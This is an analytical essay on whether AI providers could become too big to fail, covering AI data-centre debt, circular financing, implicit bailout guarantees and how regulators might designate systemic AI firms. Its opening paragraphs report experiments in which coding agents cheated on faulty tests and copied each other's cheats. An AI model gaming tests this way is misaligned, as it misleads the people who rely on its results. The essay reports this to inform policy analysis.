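Detecting the cheating didn't stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code went on to cheat, probably because the code still showed them how to pass the test. Blocking a bad result may therefore not be enough for a company that runs many agents if the other agents can still read it.

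The spread also had clear limits. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In the smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid found that agents which had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Starting agents afresh between tasks might therefore contain much of the damage.

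Behaviour could spread between companies in this way only if their agents saw each other's work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats dealings between, say, a JP Morgan agent and a Goldman Sachs agent as a separate source of risk for insurers. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control groups of agents, and says such developments make operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Vaid's experiments make that worry more plausible, but they all used programming problems with one faulty test each.

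### Debt, chips and circular deals

The financial links between AI companies and their backers are much closer to the bank model. Data centres cost so much that even very profitable companies now borrow to build them. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers, the large technology companies that build most of the data centres, will more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimates that the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

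Those commitments include leases and guarantees for separate companies that borrow to build data centres. A hyperscaler may report little debt but have promised to pay if one of these companies can't. Investors therefore find it hard to tell who would bear the losses, much as they did with some mortgage investments before 2008.

A data-centre operator can also use its chips as collateral. Suppose it borrows 70 against chips worth 100 and then fails. If other operators are in trouble too, the lender may find few buyers and sell the chips for only 50. It loses 20, and every other lender with similar collateral has to reassess what that collateral would sell for. Banks have fire sales like this too, but chips also lose value whenever a much faster one appears. AI users might benefit, though, because a new owner who bought the chips cheaply could charge less for computing power.

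Investments between suppliers and customers create another link. A chip maker might invest in an AI developer that promises to buy its chips. If the developer gets into trouble, the chip maker loses both its investment's value and the sales it expected. Anyone who lent to the chip maker because of those expected sales is worse off too. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to gauge.

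An optimist would expect an AI bust to resemble the dot-com crash rather than the 2008 financial crisis. When technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, shareholders bore most of the losses, and the United States had a mild recession but no banking crisis. In 2008, many losses fell on banks with little capital and heavy short-term debt. *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the ECB has also compared the AI boom to the dot-com bubble, but as a warning about the boom and the debt behind it.

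The optimistic view was easier to defend when technology companies paid for data centres mainly from their own profits. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* said in 2025 that they had mostly done so until then. But it cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that they would need outside money for $1.5 trillion of the $2.9 trillion of AI infrastructure spending between 2025 and 2028. About $800 billion of the outside money would come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. A collapse of the boom would resemble the dot-com crash less if lenders financed more of it.

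So far, the financial system has coped with falls in AI shares. In April 2026 the IMF said the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". In one week that November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. But if Acemoglu and colleagues are right about dense networks, surviving a shock of that size is weak evidence that the system would survive a much bigger one. The Bank of England warned that heavier losses could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

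Banks also have less room for losses than they did a year ago. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's adverse scenario, which covers more than AI, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18% the year before. They recommend extra capital requirements and limits on banks' exposure to AI and other risky sectors. Bank regulators could impose both without designating any AI provider as systemic.

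## Do AI companies have an implicit government guarantee?

Lenders to AI companies don't seem to be counting on a government rescue, judging by the interest they charge. But there seems to be no rigorous estimate of how much, if at all, an implicit guarantee lowers these companies' borrowing costs, and economists struggle to produce one even for banks. An official list of systemic AI providers might accidentally create such a guarantee, which would let them borrow more cheaply than their risks justify.

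### Measuring a guarantee from borrowing costs

A company that might not repay its loans has to pay more interest than a safe borrower. In the simplest version of the theory, the extra interest is

S = p × L × (1 − π)

where p is the chance that the company becomes insolvent in a given year, L is the share of their money that lenders would then lose, and π is the chance that the government rescues them.

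Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of insolvency each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it failed. If they expect no government rescue, they should charge an extra 60 cents a year for every $100 they lend. If they think a rescue is 95% likely, 3 cents is enough. The expectation of a rescue saves the bank 57 cents a year per $100 borrowed, even though the government never promised one.

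Economists can't directly observe whether lenders expect a rescue, so they infer it from the interest rate and an estimate of the chance of insolvency. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) did this for the largest American banks in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*. In an early version from 2019, Berndt and colleagues used a measure called distance to default. This is the gap between the value of a company's assets and the value at which its owners would let it fail, divided by how much the assets typically move in a year. A bank with assets of 100 that would fail at 90, and whose assets move by about 5% a year, has a distance of about 2. So does a manufacturer with assets of 100 that would fail at 55, but whose assets move by 30% a year (the calculation uses logarithms). The two should be about equally likely to fail. If the bank pays a much lower interest rate, its lenders probably expect a rescue.

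*Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020) reports that before 2008, lenders charged giant banks only about 10 cents extra per $100 for one-year loans. After the crisis the banks had much more capital, which should have made their loans even cheaper, but the extra interest never fell back to its old level. Duffie attributes this to lenders having seen Lehman Brothers fail and having noticed new laws that would make them bear losses.

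After adjusting for the risk of insolvency, Berndt and colleagues found that the banks' borrowing from large investors cost about 170% more than before the crisis. The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) summarises how expectations of a bailout fell over the same period. Before the crisis, market prices implied only a 5% chance that the government would let an insolvent giant bank's creditors take losses. Afterwards the figure rose to about 10% and eventually as much as 20%. The average chance of a bailout after the crisis was still about 87%, so by this estimate the reforms weakened the guarantee but left most of it in place. In the earlier example, where the full price of the risk is 60 cents, the extra interest would rise from 3 cents to about 8.

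Estimates of how much the chance of a bailout changed after the crisis are more reliable than estimates of the chance itself. Nobody knows how much creditors would lose if a giant bank failed, so in 2019 Berndt and colleagues had to assume the chance either before or after the crisis to estimate the other. A 20% chance after the crisis implied a 63% chance before it, and a zero chance after implied 49% before. The published figures are far higher, but in every case the chance of no bailout at least roughly doubles.

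Not all economists have found that expectations of a rescue changed. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, whose 2016 paper Berndt and colleagues cite, found that the Dodd-Frank Act had not significantly altered investors' expectations of support. The higher interest could also have another explanation. If lenders learned in 2008 that a bank failure would cost them more than they had thought, L rose, and they would charge more even if they still thought a rescue just as likely. Berndt told the Australian National University that the data end in 2022, so they don't cover the Swiss government's help in the emergency sale of Credit Suisse in 2023.

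### What happened when regulators named the banks

Those estimates cover all the reforms together. Event studies try to isolate the effect of the official list. They compare how a bank's shares move on the day of an announcement with how they usually move when the market rises or falls by the same amount. Suppose a bank's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of the announcement and the bank's shares rise 2%, the study attributes the extra 0.8 percentage points to the news.

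*The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) studied the shares of the 300 largest banks in 52 countries around 12 announcements. News of stricter regulation lowered the value of the banks it would affect. But when regulators or the press named particular banks as systemic, those banks' shares recovered part of the loss. The label brought extra costs and no obvious commercial benefit, so investors presumably saw it as a sign that governments would not let those banks fail.

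The Swiss Finance Institute's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* (2015) reports two further results that fit this reading. Banks that were partly state-owned gained less from being named, probably because investors already expected the state to support them. Banks facing a higher capital surcharge also gained less.

I expect share prices to be a noisy guide here, since most of the announcements came at G20 summits, where governments also announced other things.

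Prices of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, are a more direct measure of what lenders expect. In *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?*, Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues (2020) studied these prices for European banks from the first leaked list of systemically important banks in 2009 to the official list of 2017. Around the early lists, swap prices moved less for the named banks than for others. Later lists had no clear effect, perhaps because investors could already guess which banks they would name.

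The evidence suggests that designating a firm as systemically important signals a government guarantee, while the costs and failure plans that come with the designation reduce that guarantee. For the banks in Moenninghoff and colleagues' study, the costs outweighed the benefit of designation. A government that published a list of systemic AI providers without imposing similar costs or requiring failure plans would give those providers only the benefit.

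### From "backstop" to "no bailout"

The argument about AI bailouts began with a request for an explicit guarantee. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the government might provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". According to a transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), she expected a guarantee to lower the interest rate and let a company borrow more against the same chips. For example, a lender who would otherwise lend 70 against chips worth 100 might lend 90 if the government covered the losses.

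Friar soon withdrew the remark. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks* (2025) quotes his reason: "If one fails, others will take its place." He still offered help with permits and power generation.

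Senator Elizabeth Warren was not satisfied, and that month she wrote to the White House to ask whether it planned to prop up AI companies. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) describes the letter, which got no answer. In January 2026 she asked OpenAI, also by letter, when it would seek help from taxpayers. According to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), the company had promised to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years and had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

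Warren counted OpenAI's earlier requests for tax credits as part of the same campaign. Critics on the left have since used the word "bailout" even more broadly. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) applies it to a bill it describes as full of giveaways to the industry. These may be bad uses of public money, but a tax credit pays a company whether or not it gets into trouble. Only a guarantee gives the company's lenders a reason to stop worrying about failure, because it pays them if the company fails.

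Public ownership is harder to classify. The government took a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025, and *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in June that it might do the same with AI companies. The economist Jason Furman had already warned that a stake would imply the government would rescue the company if it got into trouble. The results for state-owned banks support him, and a government shareholding would probably reassure lenders more than a speech about bailouts worried them.

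By the time Jeff Schmid of the Kansas City Fed asked in August 2026 whether AI was becoming too big to fail, politicians were mostly competing to oppose bailouts. Thirteen House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against them on 29 October. The resolution (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, debt guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms that had lent to them or invested in them. Insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy.

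Democrats won the House days later, so the resolution could pass in 2027. Luckey (2026) points out in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that the resolution would still be nonbinding and would not remove any existing power to provide aid. Senator Adam Schiff called for a similar commitment on 19 November, and Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that he is preparing a Senate version.

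Some on the right also oppose a bailout. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, argues that Washington is drifting back towards the doctrine of 2008, which helped to create the Tea Party movement. But refusing a bailout is easy while no large AI company is failing. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Schiff (2026) recalls that officials called the mortgage market's problems contained, then begged Congress for a rescue, which members of both parties reluctantly approved. Lenders who remember that might not give much weight to a resolution.

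### Would a government rescue a company that isn't a bank?

Furman thinks the comparison with 2008 is wrong. "They're not banks. They're not too big to fail," he said of AI companies in an interview reported by Harikrishnan (2025) in *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*. Like others who expect a repeat of the dot-com crash, he doesn't think an AI bust would cause anything like a bank run, and he expects at worst a mild recession. He adds that technology shares are a smaller part of household wealth than housing was. Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, though his argument that the company doesn't deserve a rescue is unfavourable to it.

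He is probably right that a developer's bankruptcy would spread less than a bank's, although AI companies and their suppliers have taken on much more debt since he spoke. But governments also rescue companies for reasons unrelated to runs. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, notes that the United States rescued Lockheed in 1971 because it needed the company's weapons, and the car makers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed so many people in a politically important state.

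Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from looking too big to fail even if no bailout ever comes. Politicians who fear a stock market crash will hesitate to withdraw their support, and investors who expect a rescue will be more willing to sign large deals. Those deals give more companies and foreign governments a reason to want OpenAI to survive. Warren suspected something similar in her letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee, but she thought OpenAI might be trying to make a bailout unavoidable. Leicht doubts that a bailout is the main aim, since a rescued company might never regain investors' trust.

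If he is right, Friar's remark was a damaging mistake. The impression of a guarantee was most effective while nobody had to defend it, and the remark forced the White House to deny it.

Leicht also doubts that a bailout would happen. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which isn't a swing state. Other companies could take over its data centres and staff more easily than anyone could have reused a car factory. AI is unpopular, so rescuing an AI company would be too. By the time OpenAI needed a bailout, it would have missed its revenue targets, so it would have trouble persuading anyone that its technology was strategically indispensable.

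That last point is less convincing than it was. A developer could now fail because it borrowed too much to build data centres, even while customers depended heavily on its models. Sacks's view that others would take a failed company's place also assumes that the others survive. Leicht finds it hard to see how they could if OpenAI collapsed, given how many deals connect them. A government willing to let any one developer fail might still step in if several were failing at once.

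When Werbach and Zaring wrote in 2023, a government bailout of a large technology company seemed remote. The companies they worried about were making record profits. *Systemically Important Technology* mentions that Google earned nearly $18 billion in one quarter of 2021. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could still absorb very large losses. Developers that lose money and have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars are less able to, as are the smaller companies that borrow to build data centres for them. A bailout of one of these companies is still unlikely but no longer far-fetched.

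### Shareholders, lenders and customers

Much of this debate treats a rescue as a single thing, but the government could protect a company's lenders without saving its shareholders, or keep its service running without protecting either. Suppose an AI provider's business is worth 40 and it owes its lenders 100:

| What the government does | Money it puts in | Shareholders | Lenders | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
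| Saves the company for its owners | More than 60 | Keep something | Lose nothing | Keep the service |
| Repays lenders and takes ownership | 60 | Lose everything | Lose nothing | Keep the service |
| Lends 5 to keep the models running until a sale | 5, repaid first | Lose everything | Lose 65 | Keep the service |

Bank bailouts have mostly been of the second kind. Duffie notes that they generally wiped out the shareholders but repaid creditors in full, and the British government put £46 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland. Berndt and colleagues also model this kind of bailout. Schiff's promise not to rescue billionaire investors therefore matters most if it covers lenders, because their expectations determine how cheaply a company can borrow. Casar's resolution addresses lenders explicitly.

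Someone who cares mainly about customers should want the third option. A temporary loan costs much less, and lenders who know they will bear the losses have a reason to be careful beforehand. Ordinary bankruptcy can sometimes achieve the same result without public money, since Chapter 11 in the US lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. If a government promised only to keep a service running, lenders would still bear the losses, so they would have little reason to charge less and the promise would have little effect on bond prices.

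### What AI companies pay to borrow

The leading AI developers can't borrow at rates close to the US government's own, as they could if lenders thought the government stood behind them. In November 2026 investors expected Anthropic's debt to get a rating in the BB range, which is below investment grade, or "junk", according to *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平*, from the Chinese finance column 用钱之道 (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.18 trillion, more than JPMorgan Chase, but it was less than six years old, was not yet profitable and had promised to buy about $900 billion of computing power. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that bankers had been pressing both companies to win investment-grade ratings.

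The most revealing case is a $60 billion financing for Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guaranteed $42 billion of it, and that part carried a lower interest rate than the other $18 billion, which paid 10%. Lenders confident of a government rescue would have placed little value on Broadcom's guarantee. The comparison is imperfect because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first, which would have lowered their rate even without the guarantee.

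SpaceX's borrowing costs have risen from up to 6.65% on its first bonds to up to 8.75% on $40 billion of later loans from private lenders, according to Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*. Private loans usually cost more than bonds, so AI may not explain the whole difference. But there are signs of concern about other AI-related debt too. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* describes investors who are cautious about highly rated AI-related bonds but compete eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. The Next Web reported in August that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default had also reached a record.

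Rating agencies don't seem to assume a rescue either. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, one step above junk, and called OpenAI a key credit risk, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion that customers had contracted to pay Oracle. S&P warned that if OpenAI failed, Oracle would have data centres it couldn't fill. S&P would have worried much less about this if it had been confident that the government would keep OpenAI in business.

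None of this rules out a partial guarantee. Suppose safe debt pays 4%, so that the unguaranteed part of Anthropic's financing pays 6 percentage points more, and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a failure. That difference implies a 10% chance of failure each year if lenders expect no rescue, but a 20% chance if they think a rescue is as likely as not. Because the interest rate is the same in both cases, only an independent estimate of the risk of failure could distinguish them.

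For banks, that estimate comes largely from share prices. OpenAI doesn't have a share price yet, and 董 reports that its stock market listing has slipped to 2027. SpaceX has both listed shares and bonds, so economists could try the method on it now. They would need to compare it with companies that nobody expects the government to rescue. But SpaceX's lenders might expect help because it launches military satellites, whatever they think of its AI business.

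## How would regulators decide which providers are systemic?

A government that wants to list systemic AI providers needs a rule for choosing them. Financial regulators use two methods. They score the largest banks numerically and list those with high scores. For other American financial firms, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) studies one company at a time and votes on whether to list it. The scoring method still produces a list every year, while FSOC's list of such firms has been empty since 2018.

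### How the largest banks get a score

The Basel Committee's method for G-SIBs has five categories: size, interconnectedness (how much a bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms), substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. In each category, regulators work out the bank's share of a world total. The categories count equally, so the score is the average of the five shares:

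score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity + cross-border activity) / 5

Suppose a bank has 3% of the world total for size, 4% for interconnectedness, 2% each for complexity and cross-border activity, and 9% for substitutability, because it provides services that few other banks offer. Its score is the average of these five shares, 4%. If its share for substitutability were only 2%, its score would be 2.6%. This is how a bank like State Street can rank higher than its size suggests.

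A bank that scores above a cutoff goes on the list. Regulators then sort the listed banks into buckets by score, and each higher bucket carries a larger capital surcharge. This gives listed banks a reason to lower their scores, but the surcharge falls only when a bank drops into a lower bucket. A bank just above a boundary can do that by shrinking slightly, while a bank in the middle of a bucket gains nothing from shrinking by the same amount.

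Scores based on shares don't show when failures across a whole industry become more damaging, and this would matter more for AI than for banking. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change, though any one failure would do more damage. An AI provider could keep 20% of the market for five years while its customers went from drafting emails with its models to running payment systems on them. Its share would not reflect their greater dependence on it.

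Fixed thresholds avoid this but go out of date. Congress first applied the stricter American rules to bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat those between $100 billion and $250 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, a high threshold spares harmless banks but may miss dangerous ones, and a low threshold does the opposite. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was subject to the lightest tier of the stricter rules.

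### FSOC's four designations

FSOC has no formula for designating other financial firms. The Dodd-Frank Act gives it two grounds, which FSOC (2023) summarizes as whether a firm's "material financial distress or activities" could threaten financial stability. A solvent firm can therefore qualify because of its activities. FSOC notes that the Federal Reserve is then responsible for the rules the firm must follow.

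FSOC has used this power on four firms:

| Firm | Business | Designated | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 |
| Prudential | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 (court ruling) |

The Congressional Research Service attributes the releases to changes in the firms' businesses, court decisions and a change of philosophy among FSOC's leaders. Because the Federal Reserve never finished its rules for these firms, Prudential carried the label for five years without the full set of requirements meant to come with it. MetLife sued to remove its label, although any hint of government support should have made this arrangement attractive to the firms. Its managers presumably expected the costs to outweigh any such benefit.

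A federal district court overturned MetLife's designation 15 months after FSOC made it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links two tests in FSOC's latest proposed guidance to that court's opinion. Before designating a firm, FSOC would have to compare the costs and benefits and, to estimate the benefits, judge how likely the firm was to get into serious financial trouble.

The second test makes designation much harder because FSOC must estimate how likely a firm is to fail, as well as how much damage its failure would cause. Suppose a failure would cost the rest of the economy $200 billion and has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If stricter rules would halve the chance of failure, they are worth $500 million a year, so they pass the test if they cost $300 million a year. But if the chance of failure is 0.2%, the same rules are worth only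 $200 million a year and fail. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.2% risk, so a company could always dispute the estimate.

There is still a reasonable case for testing how likely a provider is to fail. Almost any large company would do damage if it collapsed, so a regulator who never considers the likelihood of collapse could justify almost any rule. The harder problem is that publishing the assessment might cause the failure. If officials announced that an AI developer had a serious chance of failing, its lenders might refuse to renew their loans.

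For AI providers, a test of financial distress could also select the wrong companies. A developer that loses money and borrows heavily would easily meet the test. Amazon or Google probably would not, because they are so unlikely to become insolvent, even though a long failure in their data centres would interrupt far more services. FSOC's other ground for designation, a firm's activities, better fits the danger of such an outage.

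FSOC's designations of financial infrastructure have lasted longer. The council can also designate systems that process payments or settle trades, which must then meet higher risk-management standards. The Congressional Research Service counted eight such systems in September 2024, all designated in 2012. Other firms depend on these systems every day, so they resemble an AI provider more closely than an insurer does. Their example suggests that a designation is easier to sustain when regulators know what they want the firm to do.

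### Rules that change with the president

FSOC publishes guidance on how it intends to use its power to designate firms, and has changed direction three times. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it gave priority to regulating risky activities over designating firms. In 2023, under Biden, it removed what it called "unwarranted hurdles" to designation. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), proposed on 25 March 2026, would restore most of those hurdles. FSOC's members voted for the proposal unanimously, according to the U.S. Treasury.

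Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. FSOC would designate a firm only if rules for the activity in question could not deal with the risk, or had not done so. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that FSOC would also have to consider economic growth and economic security when it analyses a risk, and would offer an "off-ramp" by telling a firm or its regulators how to reduce the risk and giving them time to do it.

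Opponents of the proposal, including Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, object in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that it would make firms that threaten financial stability harder to designate. They are right that it would, but the effect may be small. FSOC has designated no firm in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. That period includes more than two years under the looser 2023 guidance, so the guidance can't be the only obstacle.

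Mehta cites these reversals as a sign that even mature designation regimes remain subject to political cycles. A designated AI provider might reasonably hire lawyers and wait for the next election. A numerical score is less exposed to political changes because a new administration would have to change the formula for everyone to release one company.

FSOC already does some work on AI. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) mentions a presentation on its AI Working Group and a briefing on four roundtables with the private sector. But FSOC can designate only financial companies, so it couldn't designate OpenAI. Its budget is also small. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) gives a figure of $9.3 million for the coming fiscal year, which funds FSOC's office at the Treasury and that of its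 independent insurance expert. Congress would have to give a new technology council far more than that for it to understand how thousands of organisations use AI.

### Four proposals for technology and AI

Werbach and Zaring propose a technology council, TechSOC, to identify "systemically important network institutions". It would use the factors that financial regulators use, including size, interconnectedness, substitutability and leverage (how much a firm has borrowed compared with its own money).

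Werbach and Zaring stress that a small firm can matter more than its size suggests. Their example is Zoom, which had about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021 and $2.65 billion in revenue, tiny next to Google or Amazon, yet businesses and schools relied on it to keep working during the pandemic. The example is better evidence that video calling was vital than that Zoom itself was, because, as they acknowledge, Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and others also grew enormously at the time. If Zoom had failed in 2020, the harm would have depended on whether its rivals could take its customers quickly enough, which regulators couldn't have determined by counting Zoom's users.

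New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* borrows the name TechSOC for a council that would include the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission and three other bodies. It would look for "systemically important technology institutions" using four criteria:

- critical dependency, meaning that health care, energy, finance or government can't operate without the firm's software or services
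- a lack of alternatives that could take on the firm's customers if it failed
- deep integration with the financial system, for example in fraud detection or trading
- scale, measured by market value, number of users or computing power

The scale criterion refers to "defined thresholds" but gives no figures. The same plan is much more precise about banks. A bank would qualify if it had more than $250 billion in assets, if it was already a G-SIB, or if its failure would remove over 30% of its region's lending. New Consensus says these criteria leave banks no room to negotiate, which implies that technology companies would have plenty. They would also have more reason to try, since a designated company that became insolvent would turn into a public utility and its shareholders would lose everything.

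Which providers count as systemic depends heavily on how the four criteria combine. If a company had to meet all of them, a supplier used only by hospitals would not qualify, because it has no links to finance. If meeting one were enough, a popular chatbot that nobody needs could qualify because of its number of users.

Mehta proposes a "Systemically Important AI Institution" tier for laboratories. A laboratory would qualify if its failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the AI ecosystem because of its capabilities, its computing power or how deeply other organisations had integrated its systems. Including compromise is a useful addition to the bank model because thieves who stole a developer's most capable AI model could cause great harm even while the developer stayed solvent and its service kept running.

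This plan has no numerical threshold either. In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, could receive reports and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could evaluate them. Neither has the power to demand reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. Other countries would use their own agencies and a common reporting format, much as national bank regulators apply standards from the Basel Committee.

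Greg Jensen's proposal is the simplest. According to 杨's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, he told The Information that regulators should cover any company with more than a certain share of American or global AI computing power, such as 5%. He was also open to capping how much computing power one company could hold, and compared the cap to the limits some financial markets place on the size of an investor's position.

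Jensen's firm, Bridgewater, has since pitched the idea to policymakers from both parties, along with a tax on AI use. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) notes that the firm would have to pay the tax and follow the rules itself, but that its AI investments might benefit if the public accepted AI more easily.

| Proposed label | Main criteria | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
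| Systemically important network institution | Factors from financial regulation | Factors weighed together | TechSOC |
| Systemically important technology institution | Dependency, lack of alternatives, links to finance, scale | Thresholds for scale, without figures | A different TechSOC |
| Systemically Important AI Institution | Capabilities, computing power, integration | No figure | A government coordinator in each country |
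| Large holder of computing power | Share of AI computing power | About 5%, US or global | Regulators, not named |

Only Jensen's rule is close to something a regulator could apply now, and even its result depends on whether having computing power means owning it or using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, so an ownership test would cover the companies they rent from instead, while a test of use would cover both labs. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, Anthropic was using roughly 7% to 10% of the world's working AI computing power and SpaceXAI about 3.5% to 5%, which puts SpaceXAI at the threshold. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the world total, and the estimates for each company are also uncertain.

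Computing power is also a poor measure of who would suffer if a company failed. Meta would be over 5% by either test, but it uses much of its hardware to select advertisements, so its failure would hurt advertisers more than it would hurt hospitals. Meta belongs on the list if the main worry is that a few companies will gain too much power from AI, as it seems to be for Jensen. The case for including Meta is much weaker if the regulator wants to keep essential services running.

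### Scoring two invented providers

Imagine a country that adapts the G-SIB score to AI and sets the cutoff at 8%. One company runs a very popular chatbot that its customers could easily replace. The other is a small supplier whose model checks prescriptions and sorts emergency patients in many of the country's hospitals. Here are their shares of the national total in each category:

| Category | Chatbot company | Hospital supplier |
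|---|---|---|
| Size: spending on AI | 20% | 0.5% |
| Interconnectedness: other companies' products built on its models | 8% | 3% |
| Substitutability: essential work that customers couldn't move within a week | 1% | 30% |
| Complexity: separate AI systems in operation | 6% | 1% |
| Cross-border activity: sales abroad | 15% | 0.5% |
| **Score with equal weights** | **10%** | **7%** |

The chatbot company goes on the list and the hospital supplier doesn't, even though hospitals would have much more trouble if the supplier failed. Now suppose the regulator gives substitutability more weight and divides the rest equally among the other four categories:

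| Weight on substitutability | Chatbot company | Hospital supplier | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 7.0% | Chatbot company only |
| 30% | 8.9% | 9.9% | Both |
| 40% | 7.8% | 12.8% | Hospital supplier only |

The change in weights alone reverses the list. The two scores are equal when substitutability has a weight of 27.5%. No fact about AI makes 20% or 40% the correct weight, because the choice depends on what the regulator is trying to prevent. If the law left the weights open, every company near the cutoff would have a reason to lobby for the ones that favored it.

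The third category is hard to measure, which is a reason to keep the other four even if the aim is to protect customers. A regulator can find a company's size in its accounts. To find out how much essential work could move to another provider within a week, it would have to ask hospitals, banks and power companies, many of which have never tried to move it. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about banks, that size doesn't cause systemic risk but tends to go with it and is easy to measure.

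The regulator would also have to ask whether all of a provider's customers could switch at once. The chatbot company's rivals could take on any one of its customers, but they might not have enough chips for all of them. Suppose the amount of essential work that couldn't move to a rival is therefore 18 times what the first survey suggested. The chatbot company's share in this category rises from 1% to about 15%. The hospital supplier's falls from 30% to about 26%, only because the total has grown. With a 40% weight on substitutability, the chatbot company now scores 13.5% and the hospital supplier 11%, so both are on the list.

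The supplier may also have built its product on the chatbot company's model. The hospitals then depend on both companies but have a contract only with the supplier. A score based on direct customers would greatly understate the chatbot company's share of essential work. The regulator could avoid this by requiring every supplier to disclose whose models it uses, and by counting the hospitals' work towards both companies.

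The four proposals would treat these companies differently. Jensen's threshold could cover the chatbot company but not the hospital supplier, which needs few chips. Mehta's tier might cover a laboratory that many other organisations depend on. But the supplier may not be a laboratory, and its failure would hurt patients more than the AI ecosystem. The supplier clearly meets two of New Consensus's four criteria. Werbach and Zaring seem most likely to want the supplier on the list, given what they say about Zoom.

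### Getting under the threshold

Any company near a threshold has a reason to stay below it. If the threshold were 5% of computing power, a company at 6% could sell some of its data centres to a separate firm and rent them back. Hyperscalers already use a similar arrangement, in which separate companies borrow to build data centres for them. A rule that counted chips a company owns, rents or guarantees would be harder to avoid, though it would count some chips twice.

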